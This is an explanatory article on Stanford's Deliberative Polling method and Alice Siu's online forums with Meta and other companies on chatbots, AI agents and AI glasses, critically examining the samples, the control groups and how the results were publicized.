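# Alice Siu and Deliberative Polling as public input into AI governance

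## Alice Siu and how an online Deliberative Poll works

Alice Siu is a scholar of political communication at Stanford University and associate director of its Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab runs Deliberative Polls, in which researchers recruit a sample of the public and survey them on an issue. Participants then get briefing papers, access to experts, and time to study and discuss the issue before researchers survey them again. Since 2023, Siu has helped run such polls on AI chatbots, AI agents, AI glasses and AI law, several of them with Meta and one with six companies.

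Siu earned her degrees in economics, public policy and political science, and her doctorate in communication, all at Stanford. She has advised political leaders in China, Brazil and Argentina, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Alice Siu*, her profile at the Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, which houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab. She studies what happens during a deliberation, such as whether social class affects who takes part and how good the arguments are. James Fishkin, the lab's director, devised Deliberative Polling in 1988. It has since been used in more than 150 polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Our Team*, and governments in Texas, Mongolia, Japan and South Korea, among others, have drawn on the polls when making decisions.

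### Why survey people twice

Fishkin's case starts from a fault in ordinary opinion polls. A good poll reaches a fair cross-section of the public, but most of those people answer without having thought much about the question. They have little reason to think harder, because forming a careful view of electricity pricing, for example, takes several evenings, and one person's view changes nothing. Public hearings and open online consultations have the opposite problem. Their participants may know the subject well, but they are self-selected and tend to have strong feelings or something at stake.

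A Deliberative Poll tries to capture the views of a cross-section of the public who have thought about an issue. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, say it aims to find out what people would think about a topic if they could consider it under good conditions. The result is not a forecast of public opinion, because most people will never deliberate about the issue and may keep their existing views.

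Much depends on what counts as "good conditions". *An Exploratory Study on the Feasibility of Conducting Deliberative Polling®* (López Guardiola, Pardo Ríos and colleagues, 2026), which Siu co-wrote, lists the conditions Fishkin uses. People need accurate and balanced information. Each side should answer the other's arguments (substantive balance), and the participants should together hold the range of views found in the public (diversity). They should weigh arguments on their merits (conscientiousness), regardless of who makes them (equal consideration).

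### One poll from start to finish

The first large poll to use Stanford's own discussion software took place in April 2020 and covered the future of solar power in Tokyo. It illustrates the sequence.

Organizers begin by inviting a random sample of people to take part, usually for pay. In Tokyo, 156 residents accepted, and the group matched the city's population in age and gender. They answered the opening questionnaire before any discussion. Participants in a Deliberative Poll also receive briefing materials that set out specific proposals with arguments for and against each. Outside advisers vet the materials for balance beforehand.

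Participants then meet in small groups. At in-person polls, a trained moderator sits with each group. According to Gelauff and colleagues, moderators may not give opinions, call for a show of hands, add outside information or correct false statements, so participants rely on the briefing, each other and the experts to correct errors. The groups are not asked to reach agreement.

Each group produces a couple of questions for a plenary session, where a panel of experts with competing views answers them. The Tokyo participants spent an hour in groups of 8 to 12 and an hour listening to the panel, then did both again for a second agenda. They finished with 45 minutes of debriefing and filled in the final questionnaire straight afterwards.

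A control group answers both questionnaires but gets no briefing and does not deliberate. Researchers then calculate a difference in differences:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose support for a proposal rises from 50 to 62 percent among participants and from 50 to 53 percent in the control group. The estimated effect is 12 minus 3, or 9 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that moved both groups alike, such as a news story or seeing the same questions twice, along with any fixed gap between the groups at the start. The estimate can still be wrong if one group changes its mind more readily than the other. It also combines the effects of the briefing, the conversation and the expert panel, so it can't show which of them shifted opinion.

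### The automated moderator

Flying a few hundred people to one place and training moderators for them is expensive. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, Siu says another reason to look for an alternative is that some moderators add too much of their own view even after repeated training, which can discourage citizens from saying what they think. She says this problem grows with the number of groups.

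The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform is video discussion software that the lab developed with the Crowdsourced Democracy Team of Ashish Goel, a professor of management science and engineering at Stanford. Development started in 2018. Gelauff and colleagues report that more than 30,000 people had deliberated on the platform by the end of 2025. They credit Siu with bringing in many of the partners and with being the "Voice of the Platform" in English and Chinese.

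A room on the platform ideally holds 8 to 15 people, and every microphone starts muted. Whoever wants to talk clicks a button to join a queue that everyone can see. A turn lasts 45 seconds by default. Anyone may interrupt for 15 seconds, during which the speaker's clock stops. The developers also tried a weighted queue that divided time slightly more evenly, but early testing favored the plain queue because people could see how it worked.

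When someone has not spoken for about three minutes, a written prompt appears on that person's screen alone. Some prompts use the person's name, and some quote the argument from the briefing that the group has discussed least. Since 2022, the developers have had the software withhold some prompts at random so that they can measure whether prompting works. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) compared 27,899 prompts that appeared with 5,222 that did not. People asked to speak within 30 seconds about 10 percent of the time after a prompt and 6 percent of the time without one, a relative increase of 65 percent. The effect had nearly vanished by the fourth prompt. Siu and her co-authors also had the language model GPT-4 rate what people said, after checking its ratings against those of eight human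 annotators. Prompted remarks scored about as well as unprompted ones.

To detect incivility, the software transcribes speech as it happens and checks the text against a list of words and a toxicity score. Participants can also report each other. If the complaint is about abuse or straying off topic, the other members of the room vote privately on whether there is a problem. The result goes to a human supervisor, who can mute or remove the offender. A few supervisors can watch many rooms at once. The early polls produced few examples of bad behavior, so it is hard to say how well this would work in a hostile room.

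The agenda normally contains three to six proposals, each with its own time allowance. Any participant can call a vote to move on, which passes if more than half of the responses, and at least two people, are in favor. The software prompts the group to wrap up at 90 and 100 percent of the allowance and moves it on regardless at 120 percent, so that all rooms finish together.

Each group spends the last 15 minutes writing questions for the experts. Each member can submit one, and all members rank the list. Higher rankings earn a question more points, and the group discusses and edits the questions with the most points first. Members then vote twice to choose the two questions to send forward. They see the first result before the second vote, so they can avoid sending near-duplicates. Dozens of rooms produce far too many questions for one panel, so a separate program picks or drafts a short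 list that covers the main clusters.

Stanford calls the platform "AI-assisted", but it moderates discussions mostly through timers, a queue and majority votes. AI transcribes the discussion, scores toxicity, tracks which arguments have come up and helps sort the questions. The developers chose not to have a chatbot lead the discussion because they want participants to address each other.

### How it compares with human moderators

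Gelauff, Goel, Siu, Fishkin and colleagues published the first comparison in 2023. They compared the 2020 Tokyo poll with two in-person polls in Japan that had human moderators, one in Tokyo in 2012 on energy and environmental policy and one in Sapporo in 2014 on snow removal. All three polls asked participants to rate the experience from 0 to 10. The table shows the share who answered 6 or more.

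| | Tokyo 2012, in person | Sapporo 2014, in person | Tokyo 2020, platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 285 | 204 | 156 |
| Group members took part relatively equally | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| Opposing arguments got consideration | 30% | 44% | 55% |
| Discussion covered the important aspects | 63% | 58% | 60% |

Speaking time was also more even between men and women. In 2012, men spoke 996 words on average and women 689. On the platform, men averaged 293 seconds and women 302. Income and education made no significant difference, but older people talked more, as they had in 2012.

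This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The polls took place years apart with different people and different agendas, and nobody randomly assigned participants to a format. The ratings measure how content people were rather than how well they reasoned. The developers were also testing their own product and could not tell which of its features mattered.

A 2023 trial in Finland compared online and face-to-face deliberation. Researchers recruited 671 people for a "Citizens' Parliament" through a stratified random sample and randomly assigned them to meet face to face with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online on the Stanford platform. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, lists Siu as a co-author, but most of the team worked at Finnish universities. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all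 three formats. Kaisa Herne of Tampere University, quoted in Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, concluded that automated moderation is a viable way of involving people. With 671 participants split three ways, the trial could easily have missed a small difference between formats, but a large one seems unlikely, at least in a country with Finland's internet connections.

In May 2025, a team led from the University of Lausanne ran a poll on agricultural policy in Nepal, where conditions are harder. The team used the platform with sound only, and Gelauff and colleagues say the Finnish result mostly held up. López Guardiola and colleagues have also tried the format in virtual reality, with human moderators and 30 volunteers recruited mainly through social media. Their trial shows very little beyond the fact that such a session can take place.

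### Objections to the method

People in groups influence each other for bad reasons as well as good ones. Confident and well-educated people may dominate, and a group that leans one way may move further in that direction as it talks. Fishkin tries to limit these effects by never asking participants to reach agreement and by collecting their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, so nobody has to defend changing their mind, or not changing it, in front of the others.

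Siu examined the domination worry in 2017, reporting on one face-to-face poll and four remote ones. She found no statistically significant difference in participation between more privileged people (those who were male, white, better educated or better paid) and others. In 2015, however, Gerber had found that women, working-class participants and people from the newer member states spoke substantially less in a face-to-face poll of European Union citizens. Judging by Tokyo, the queue and the prompts probably help even out participation. But equal speaking time does not guarantee equal influence, since a group can listen to someone for 45 seconds and still disregard what they said.

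Most of the Stanford group's evidence suggests that deliberation moderates people's views rather than pushing them to extremes. Siu and Yasmeena Khan reported in 2023 that college students moderated their political views even in groups of like-minded people. Stanford University's announcement of a talk by Siu, *Leveraging Technology and Deliberation to Revitalize Democracy*, cites two online polls of Americans, both called America in One Room, as evidence that deliberation reduces polarization and that the effects last. Almost all of this evidence comes from people who run Deliberative Polls. A fall in polarization also would not show that the new opinions are better, since a group can converge on a mistake.

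The briefing is a more serious worry because whoever writes it decides which proposals participants consider and which arguments count as the main ones. Stanford's safeguards are the outside advisers and the experts who disagree, and researchers ask participants afterwards whether the materials were balanced. Most say they were, but people new to a subject have difficulty noticing what a briefing left out. The software also increases the briefing's influence by keeping its arguments on screen during the discussion and repeating them in some prompts.

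A random invitation does not produce a random sample if most people decline it. Organizers can pay participants, lend equipment and weight the results to match the population, but weighting does not correct for traits that nobody measured, such as a taste for discussion. Gelauff and colleagues point to a Norwegian design that partly addresses this problem. Two groups deliberated on different topics, and each served as the other's control, so everyone in the comparison had agreed to take part. This makes the estimated change more trustworthy, though the volunteers may still differ from the people who stayed away. Meeting online helps carers and people who cannot travel, but hurts those without a quiet room or much confidence with computers. The automated moderator may also put some people off. In a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, respondents were less willing to join a deliberation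 facilitated by AI than one facilitated by humans.

### The metaverse forum of December 2022

Stanford's first poll with Meta used the method on a much larger scale. Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced the Community Forum, the company's name for the public deliberations it sponsors, and announced one for that December on bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Stanford CDDRL's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that more than 6,300 social media users from 32 countries deliberated over a weekend on 56 proposals, while a control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires. Support for giving platform owners access to video capture in members-only spaces rose from 59 to 71 percent. Harsher measures drew less support, with 43 percent in favor of removing spaces where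 bullying kept recurring and 54 percent in favor of stopping the creators of such spaces from making money off them. Scores on nine factual questions rose by about ten percentage points, and 79 percent of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. Gelauff and colleagues' tabulation of the platform's records shows 7,863 people assigned to rooms, so nearly a fifth of those who started are missing from the before-and-after comparison. Meta describes the forum as a proof-of-concept pilot, and ten months later it returned to Stanford for a poll on AI chatbots.

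## The 2023 forum on AI chatbots

The chatbot forum took place on October 28 and 29, 2023. Meta sponsored it, Stanford ran the poll, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioral science to policy, wrote the briefing. Meta wrote in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) that it wanted to learn how people would like AI models to behave on "nuanced topics", so that the answers could inform its products and policies. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), for which Siu is the corresponding author, gives the full results.

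A total of 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 served as controls. The polling firm YouGov recruited a separate sample in each country, which deliberated in its own language. All four groups considered the same 38 proposals, on matters such as where chatbots should get their information, what they may do with users' data and how human they should seem.

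Democracy Technologies, a news site that observed some of the rooms, describes a 50-page information pack and two sessions of about three hours, each ending with a panel of six experts. When one group reached the proposal on romantic relationships with chatbots, the first speaker cited the film *Her* and saw no problem as long as users knew what they were talking to. Another found the idea creepy, then wondered if it might be less harmful than prostitution. Some rooms went less well. Many people did not realize they could end their 45-second turns early, so groups sat in silence until the time ran out, and some participants kept their cameras off and said nothing.

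### Who the participants were

YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, who sign themselves up to take surveys, and 5,476 said they were interested in an online deliberation. The organizers invited 3,974 of these to the forum and kept the other 1,502 as controls. About 39 percent of the people invited attended and completed the second questionnaire, so the participants were about 9.4 percent of those YouGov interviewed.

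Chang and colleagues nonetheless say that the results generalize to the population of each country because YouGov weighted them by age, gender and education, and by race in the United States. The weights do not adjust for interest in AI, and the American sample looks very unusual in that respect. Before the event, 59.5 percent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. According to Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT*, only 18 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, and just 44 percent had by February 2026. Pew recruits its panel members through random sampling of home addresses, as its *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* explains. Pew asked only about ChatGPT in 2023, but that is unlikely to explain much of a 40-point gap.

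Americans who had used a chatbot were 20 to 30 points more in favor of letting informed users do as they like with one, including for romance, than those who had not. If chatbot users had made up 18 percent of the sample and that gap had stayed the same, overall support would have been roughly 8 to 12 points lower.

Some of the weights also depend on very few people. Brazilians with no more than a primary education make up 7.7 percent of the participants in one table and 21.7 percent in another, probably because only the second figure is weighted. If so, 26 people account for more than a fifth of the Brazilian result. Chang and colleagues also report that Spaniards with only a primary education differed from other Spaniards by 30 to 40 points on one proposal, but the report's percentages imply that there were only about four people in this group.

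Chang and colleagues also compare the opening opinions of participants and controls, which were mostly similar, and take this as evidence that the participants' attitudes were representative. But the controls had also said they were interested in deliberating, so the comparison can't show how either group differed from the two-thirds of respondents who were not interested. It is safer to treat the results as the informed views of people willing to spend a weekend discussing AI, who probably like chatbots more than most people do.

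### What they wanted from chatbots

The table gives the share in favor after deliberating, with the share beforehand in brackets.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 78% (73%) | 78% (78%) | 77% (70%) | 73% (68%) |
| Let informed users use chatbots any way they like, including romance | 38% (38%) | 37% (26%) | 37% (30%) | 37% (37%) |
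| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if users are unaware | 24% (27%) | 15% (17%) | 19% (18%) | 19% (23%) |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if users know | 63% (53%) | 58% (53%) | 62% (46%) | 52% (47%) |
| Use past conversations, even if users are unaware | 30% (42%) | 25% (34%) | 38% (45%) | 34% (44%) |
| Use past conversations if users know | 78% (78%) | 74% (77%) | 84% (73%) | 75% (67%) |
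| Use past conversations if users know and can delete their history | 83% (77%) | 81% (78%) | 88% (75%) | 78% (67%) |
| Use online activity with the user's permission | 83% (84%) | 58% (59%) | 80% (72%) | 71% (68%) |

A majority in every country supported humanlike chatbots if users knew about it, but between 64 and 79 percent opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users. Most participants did not want constant reminders, though. The share who wanted a chatbot to identify itself with every reply fell from 34 to 19 percent among Americans and from 22 to 6 percent among Spaniards. Most who changed their minds moved to periodic reminders or a single notice at registration, and no option won a majority in any country.

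Germans were the most protective of their data. Support for chatbots being humanlike at all rose from 38 to 54 percent in Spain and moved by no more than 4 points in any other country. The Brazilian answers are harder to interpret. 64 percent agreed that users should be able to interact with chatbots in any legal way they want, and 78 percent that chatbots should stick to friendly companionship, so at least 42 percent must have agreed with both. Some people may have agreed with each statement as it came up without weighing it against the others.

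In the final survey, 46 to 47 percent of participants in Spain and Brazil opposed letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots and 37 to 38 percent were in favor, about the same as in Germany and the United States. The Behavioural Insights Team, however, analyzed a sample of the discussions and concluded that people in Spain and Brazil felt strongly against such relationships. The people who spoke up may not have been typical of their discussion groups.

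Within countries, the sharpest division was by age in the United States. Before the event, people aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 points more favorable than older participants to romantic and other unrestricted uses, and the gap shrank only a little afterward. In Germany, about 60 percent of men and 35 percent of women would let chatbots give answers that some people find offensive, and deliberation barely changed that gap.

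Chang and colleagues tested what participants had learned with five factual questions, all of which the briefing answered. Germans, Spaniards and Americans improved on every question, by 3 to 21 points, and Brazilians improved on four and did slightly worse on the fifth. The biggest gain was on what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up. Correct answers to that question rose from 40 to 60 percent in Germany and from 34 to 50 percent in the United States. But only 24 percent of American participants could say afterwards what kind of data language models train on. The report gives no scores for the controls, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice.

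There is better evidence that the forum helped people form opinions. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues found in *Beyond Polarization* (2026) that "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2 to 5.9 percent among participants, but only from 8.3 to 8.2 percent among controls. Opinion formation also explains some of the apparent persuasion. Among Germans, support for making informational chatbots predictable rose from 63 to 75 percent, while opposition fell by less than a point. Nearly all of the increase corresponds to a drop in "don't know" answers from 14 to 3 percent.

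### Subtracting the controls

The before-and-after figures do not show how much the forum itself changed people's views. One example is the proposal that chatbots should use past conversations even if users are unaware of it. People rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), and the average ratings changed as follows.

| | Participants | Controls | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
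| Brazil | 5.08 to 4.02 | 5.75 to 5.85 | −1.148 |
| Germany | 4.14 to 3.23 | 4.43 to 3.98 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 5.04 to 4.34 | 5.07 to 4.85 | −0.491 |
| United States | 5.11 to 4.15 | 5.14 to 4.77 | −0.595 |

The American participants' average fell by 0.97 and the American controls' by about 0.37. The difference of −0.60 matches the reported −0.595 apart from rounding, so about three-fifths of the participants' fall looks like an effect of the forum. The rest would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because answering the question once made people think about it. German participants moved almost as far as the Americans, but German controls moved too, and the difference between the two German groups could be due to chance.

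The comparison began on a sound basis, since both controls and participants had expressed interest and, according to Goyal and colleagues, were randomly assigned to their groups. But 74 percent of the controls finished the study, compared with only 39 percent of the people invited to deliberate. The participants who remained are a keener group, so randomization no longer guarantees that they resemble the controls.

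The problem is clearest in Germany. Before the event, German participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 items compared, against three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. Chang and colleagues point out that the gaps were small, at most 1.1 points. But survey answers are noisy, and any part of a gap that comes from noise tends to disappear when people answer again. Five of Germany's eight significant effects are on items where the groups differed at the start, and in all five the change reduced the initial gap. The largest effect, 1.009 points, is on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants rose by only 0.48 on that item, and the rest of the effect comes from a fall of 0.53 among the controls.

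Of the 144 comparisons across the four countries, 30 are significant at the 5 percent level: 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. About 7 would reach that level by chance if the forum had no effect. Four of the 30 also pass the stricter 0.1 percent level, where chance would rarely produce even one. The forum clearly changed some opinions, but this count is weak evidence for the United States alone, since chance would produce four or more significant results out of 36 about one time in ten.

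Two of the 30 deserve less weight. Both concern a multiple-choice question about how often a chatbot should identify itself. The published averages match the result of numbering the four options 1 to 4 and counting "don't know" as 5, and a change in such an average has no clear meaning.

### Opinions that stayed put

Most of the comparisons show no significant change, and Chang and colleagues argue that these results are findings too. People who consider an issue carefully may well conclude that they were right the first time. For example, support for letting informed Americans have romantic relationships with chatbots was 37 percent both before and after deliberation. A company that wants to know people's considered opinions learns as much from an unchanged result like this as from a changed one.

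The forum could still have moved opinion by a third of a point on the 0-to-10 scale for many of the proposals with non-significant results. With a few hundred people in each group, no effect smaller than 0.43 points reached significance.

A steady average can also hide people moving in opposite directions. Goyal and colleagues, who include two of the platform's developers, looked for this with Kendall's tau, a measure that equals 1 if everyone keeps the same rank relative to everyone else and is close to 0 if the second ranking is unrelated to the first. It was lower for participants than for controls on 41 of 44 questions, with a median of 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls. They see the extra reshuffling as a possible sign that participants reconsidered their views, but it might also come from tired people answering less carefully at the end of a long weekend. The controls' figure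 is also low, which suggests that many people did not have firm views on these questions in the first place.

### Was it the discussion?

Even a solid difference-in-differences estimate measures the effect of the whole event, including the briefing and the expert panels. The same advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts. The share of participants who had used a chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 points between the surveys, so some tried one for the first time during that period. Isolating the effect of discussion would require another group that got the briefing but did not deliberate.

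In a later experiment, reported in *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six AI models. On the 34 of the experiment's 65 proposals that came from the 2023 forum, opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of the forum's American participants. People who chatted about travel instead showed no such pattern. So it seems that people can shift in much the same way without meeting fellow citizens, which would make sense if the arguments caused most of the shift.

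Opinions became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations but converged at the forum. Hearing from people who disagree may therefore have a separate effect, although opinions in the forum's control group also converged somewhat. Hewitt and colleagues propose using Deliberative Polls as a standard for judging whether chatbots influence people in acceptable ways. They concede that no briefing can be wholly neutral and that polls on AI go out of date quickly.

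### The rise in positive views of AI

Stanford and Meta most publicized the finding that participants became more positive about AI after deliberating. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent in the United States, from 56.4 to 61.0 percent in Germany, from 65.8 to 74.6 percent in Spain and from 77.6 to 81.7 percent in Brazil. In Stanford CDDRL's announcement, *Navigating the Future of AI*, Siu said the shift "underscores the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion". According to the announcement, the control groups ensured that the outcomes reflected the effects of deliberation.

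For this question, the published results do not support that claim. The question is missing from the table of differences in differences, and neither the body of the report nor its appendix gives a figure for the controls. The four before-and-after increases are statistically significant, but that does not establish what caused them. Controls became significantly more accepting of some related proposals without attending a forum. This happened among Americans for humanlike chatbots, and among Spaniards and Brazilians for unrestricted use, including romance. A rise of 4 or 5 points could be partly or wholly the same kind of change, though Spain's 8.8-point rise would be harder to explain this way. Siu also called the shift especially notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI, but the report does not break down the results for this question by previous use.

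In Meta's announcement, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer wrote that deliberation had shifted people's views by up to 20.5 percent on some questions. The only change of that size in the report is the German gain on the factual question about hallucinations. Broxmeyer also wrote that deliberation raised agreement with using past conversations if people know about it. Agreement rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. After subtracting the change in the control group, the American effect on the rating scale is 0.00.

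The trade press mostly accepted the announcements without question. Social Media Today repeated Meta's summary. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* inferred that people become more receptive to generative AI the more they talk about it, and suggested that the industry could benefit from advertising campaigns that teach consumers about the technology. If Stanford asked the control group the same question, publishing their answers would show how much of the rise came from the forum.

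## Polls on AI agents, AI glasses and AI law, 2024 to 2026

Meta sponsored its next poll with Stanford in October 2024, on AI agents, which take actions for users as well as answering their questions. The company wanted to hear from more people in the Global South. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Another 1,033 people served as controls.

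Each country had its own sample, so Chang and colleagues treat this forum as five independent deliberations in their April 2025 report. The national samples are small. Serban, in *Deliberating AI in India*, counts 271 Indians who deliberated and answered the final survey, which leaves an average of 154 people in each of the other countries. In a sample of 154, chance alone can move a result near 50 percent by about 8 points in either direction.

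### What people wanted from AI agents

The 19 proposals covered how personal and proactive agents should be and how they should behave toward users. According to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants preferred choosing what an agent remembers about them to having memory on by default or being asked for permission only once. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything and to be open about the tasks they complete. They found it more acceptable for an agent to help with a real-life relationship if the other person knew. In India, Serban found the largest gain, 17.9 percent, for letting users select and update their data settings.

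Summaries of the forum differ on how much participants liked humanlike agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* lists support for humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues as a key finding. CDDRL adds that participants wanted users to know when an agent was doing this. Serban describes the Indian participants as cautious about humanlike interaction and relationships. Across the forum, support fell for the idea that people will feel less lonely with AI. These findings fit the 2023 forum, where support for humanlike chatbots depended on whether users knew about it.

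Meta concludes that the public in these countries "supports a vision for personalized AI", and connects the findings to the "personal superintelligence" it expects soon. This overstates the results, because participants supported memory on the condition that users could see and control it. It is also unsurprising that people prefer the version of a feature with controls, since they give up little except some convenience by choosing it.

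The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by 8 to 12 points in four of the five countries (Nigeria, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and India), according to a table the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published later. In South Africa it rose by only about 1 point, from 62.7 to 63.8 percent, so attending a forum does not automatically make people more positive about AI. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70 percent to 84 percent.

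CDDRL reports that participants and controls had similar demographics and similar attitudes toward AI. Chang and colleagues write that the control group is mainly meant to show that any changes result from the event. Showing this would require data on how the controls' opinions changed, which the summaries by Stanford, Meta and Serban don't include.

### Six companies and one forum

Stanford convened the Industry-Wide Forum, which began with Meta, PayPal, the software company Oracle and Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. DoorDash and Microsoft joined before the forum met in November 2025. In its announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab openly described the commercial benefits. It said the forum would improve "product market fit" by showing companies what users want from AI agents, build trust with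 users and help the industry develop standards. Stanford did not disclose in its announcements who paid for the forum.

According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India took part. The briefing's reviewers came from universities and nonprofits, including Ashoka University in India, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI. Some also answered participants' questions as panel experts. The Collective Intelligence Project also advised the companies and described itself as a partner of the forum in its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, so it was less independent of the organizers than an outside reviewer would be.

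Participants were happy to give agents repetitive and low-risk tasks but were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before finalizing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture, as long as the agent asks about it instead of inferring it from location or language.

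The approval finding is the most useful of these for agent designers, but it doesn't show how often an agent should ask for approval. In 2023, few participants wanted a chatbot to identify itself with every reply. People may tire of approval requests in the same way, and approval is a weak safeguard if users give it without reading the requests.

Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary gives percentages or mentions a control group. "Cautious" might mean that 45 percent of participants supported medical uses or that 15 percent did, and a company would interpret those results very differently. The two accounts also do not separate Americans' answers from Indians', although the two groups disagreed about a lot when Stanford asked them about AI glasses that same month. Stanford directs readers who want a full briefing to Siu.

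Siu also announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider scope. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's list of its AI polls, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, includes no results from the second forum.

### AI glasses

Meta sponsored another forum in November 2025, on glasses with a camera and an AI assistant. Meta was developing such products, so it had a direct interest in the answers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's American report covers 319 participants, and the companion report on India, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), covers 261. The table gives the share in favor after deliberating, with the share beforehand in brackets.

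| Proposal | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses capture only what the user directs them to | 85.5% (72.5%) | 81.2% (81.0%) |
| Glasses work out what to capture but ask first | 46.0% (41.3%) | 76.1% (70.1%) |
| Glasses decide by themselves when to capture | 16.0% (18.2%) | 39.4% (52.5%) |
| Users decide how to use glasses in public | 67.9% (59.2%) | 71.4% (73.3%) |
| Governments decide how people use them in public | 38.9% (31.6%) | 74.1% (64.9%) |
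| Companies decide how people use them in public | 23.9% (22.7%) | 53.3% (57.6%) |
| The AI assistant decides how people use them in public | 19.6% (21.5%) | 50.0% (62.4%) |
| No rules for use in public | 24.3% (35.8%) | 37.0% (42.2%) |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use them there | 80.4% (62.7%) | 79.6% (75.0%) |

Among Americans, support for user-directed capture rose by 13 points, while "don't know" answers fell by about 8 points and opposition by about 5. Support for letting the glasses decide by themselves hardly changed, but opposition rose from 54.7 to 72.7 percent. Participants worried about bystanders who did not want to be filmed and about leaks of their own data. They made exceptions for emergencies and for people with disabilities, who might need the glasses to interpret their surroundings continuously.

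Americans also turned against having no rules in public, but they did not clearly agree on who should make them. Support for government rules rose by 7 points, but "don't know" answers fell by about as much, and the small increase in the average rating was not statistically significant. Some participants distrusted the government's motives or doubted that it could enforce any rules. Preferences were clearer for workplaces and schools, where support for letting the institution decide rose by nearly 18 points.

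As in Brazil in 2023, many Indians agreed with proposals that seem to conflict. At least 45 percent must have wanted both governments and users to decide how people use the glasses in public. Half were also willing to leave the decision to the AI assistant. Stanford and Meta both report a slight Indian preference for government rules in public, but a gap of less than 3 points among 261 people is not worth much. A habit of agreeing with survey statements could explain these overlaps, and might also explain part of the difference between the two countries. Still, Indians did turn firmly against autonomous capture, which lost 13 points of support. (The text of the Indian report gives the final figure as 29.4 percent, but the table's 39.4 percent is the one that adds up.)

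After deliberating, 84.8 percent of Indian participants thought AI glasses would improve their ability to do what they need to do at work, compared with 35.8 percent of American participants.

Stanford describes both samples as representative of the general population. The American sample looks plausible on age and education. In the Indian sample, 45 percent of participants had degrees and only 18 percent lived in rural areas, although most Indians live in rural areas and few adults there have degrees. The Indian report is also inconsistent about gender, with 61.8 percent of participants listed as men in one table and as women in another.

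### The briefing chatbot

The glasses forum added a chatbot to the method. Before the event, participants could ask it questions, which it answered using only the briefing. Among participants, 56.5 percent of Americans and 85.2 percent of Indians used it. The chatbot probably helped people who would rather ask questions than read a long document. It also gave the briefing more influence, because it would not answer questions about anything the briefing left out. Since participants chose whether to use the chatbot, comparing users with non-users would not show how it affected their opinions.

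Afterwards, 20 percent of American participants and 50.9 percent of Indian participants agreed that the discussion platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". This should worry Stanford, because the software is supposed to be neutral. The Indian figure may again reflect a tendency to agree with whatever the survey proposes. If so, Indian participants' favorable ratings of the event should also be discounted, including the 91.4 percent who said they learned about people very different from themselves.

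Participants learned some of the vocabulary. The share who could identify a description of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, rose from 51.2 to 78.7 percent in the United States and from 57.0 to 74.7 percent in India. The share who chose the right description of AI wearables, the subject of the forum, rose from 46.1 to 60.3 percent in the United States but fell slightly in India, to a third. In both countries, no more than 16 percent knew what kind of data language models use.

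### The missing half of the control group

Stanford writes in both reports that the control group makes it possible to isolate opinion changes caused by the event, but it compares participants with controls only before deliberation. The American groups differed on two proposals about letting the AI assistant decide how people use the glasses, and the controls rated both about 0.8 points higher. The Indian groups did not differ on any proposal, though the controls were somewhat less educated. Neither report gives the number of controls or their later answers.

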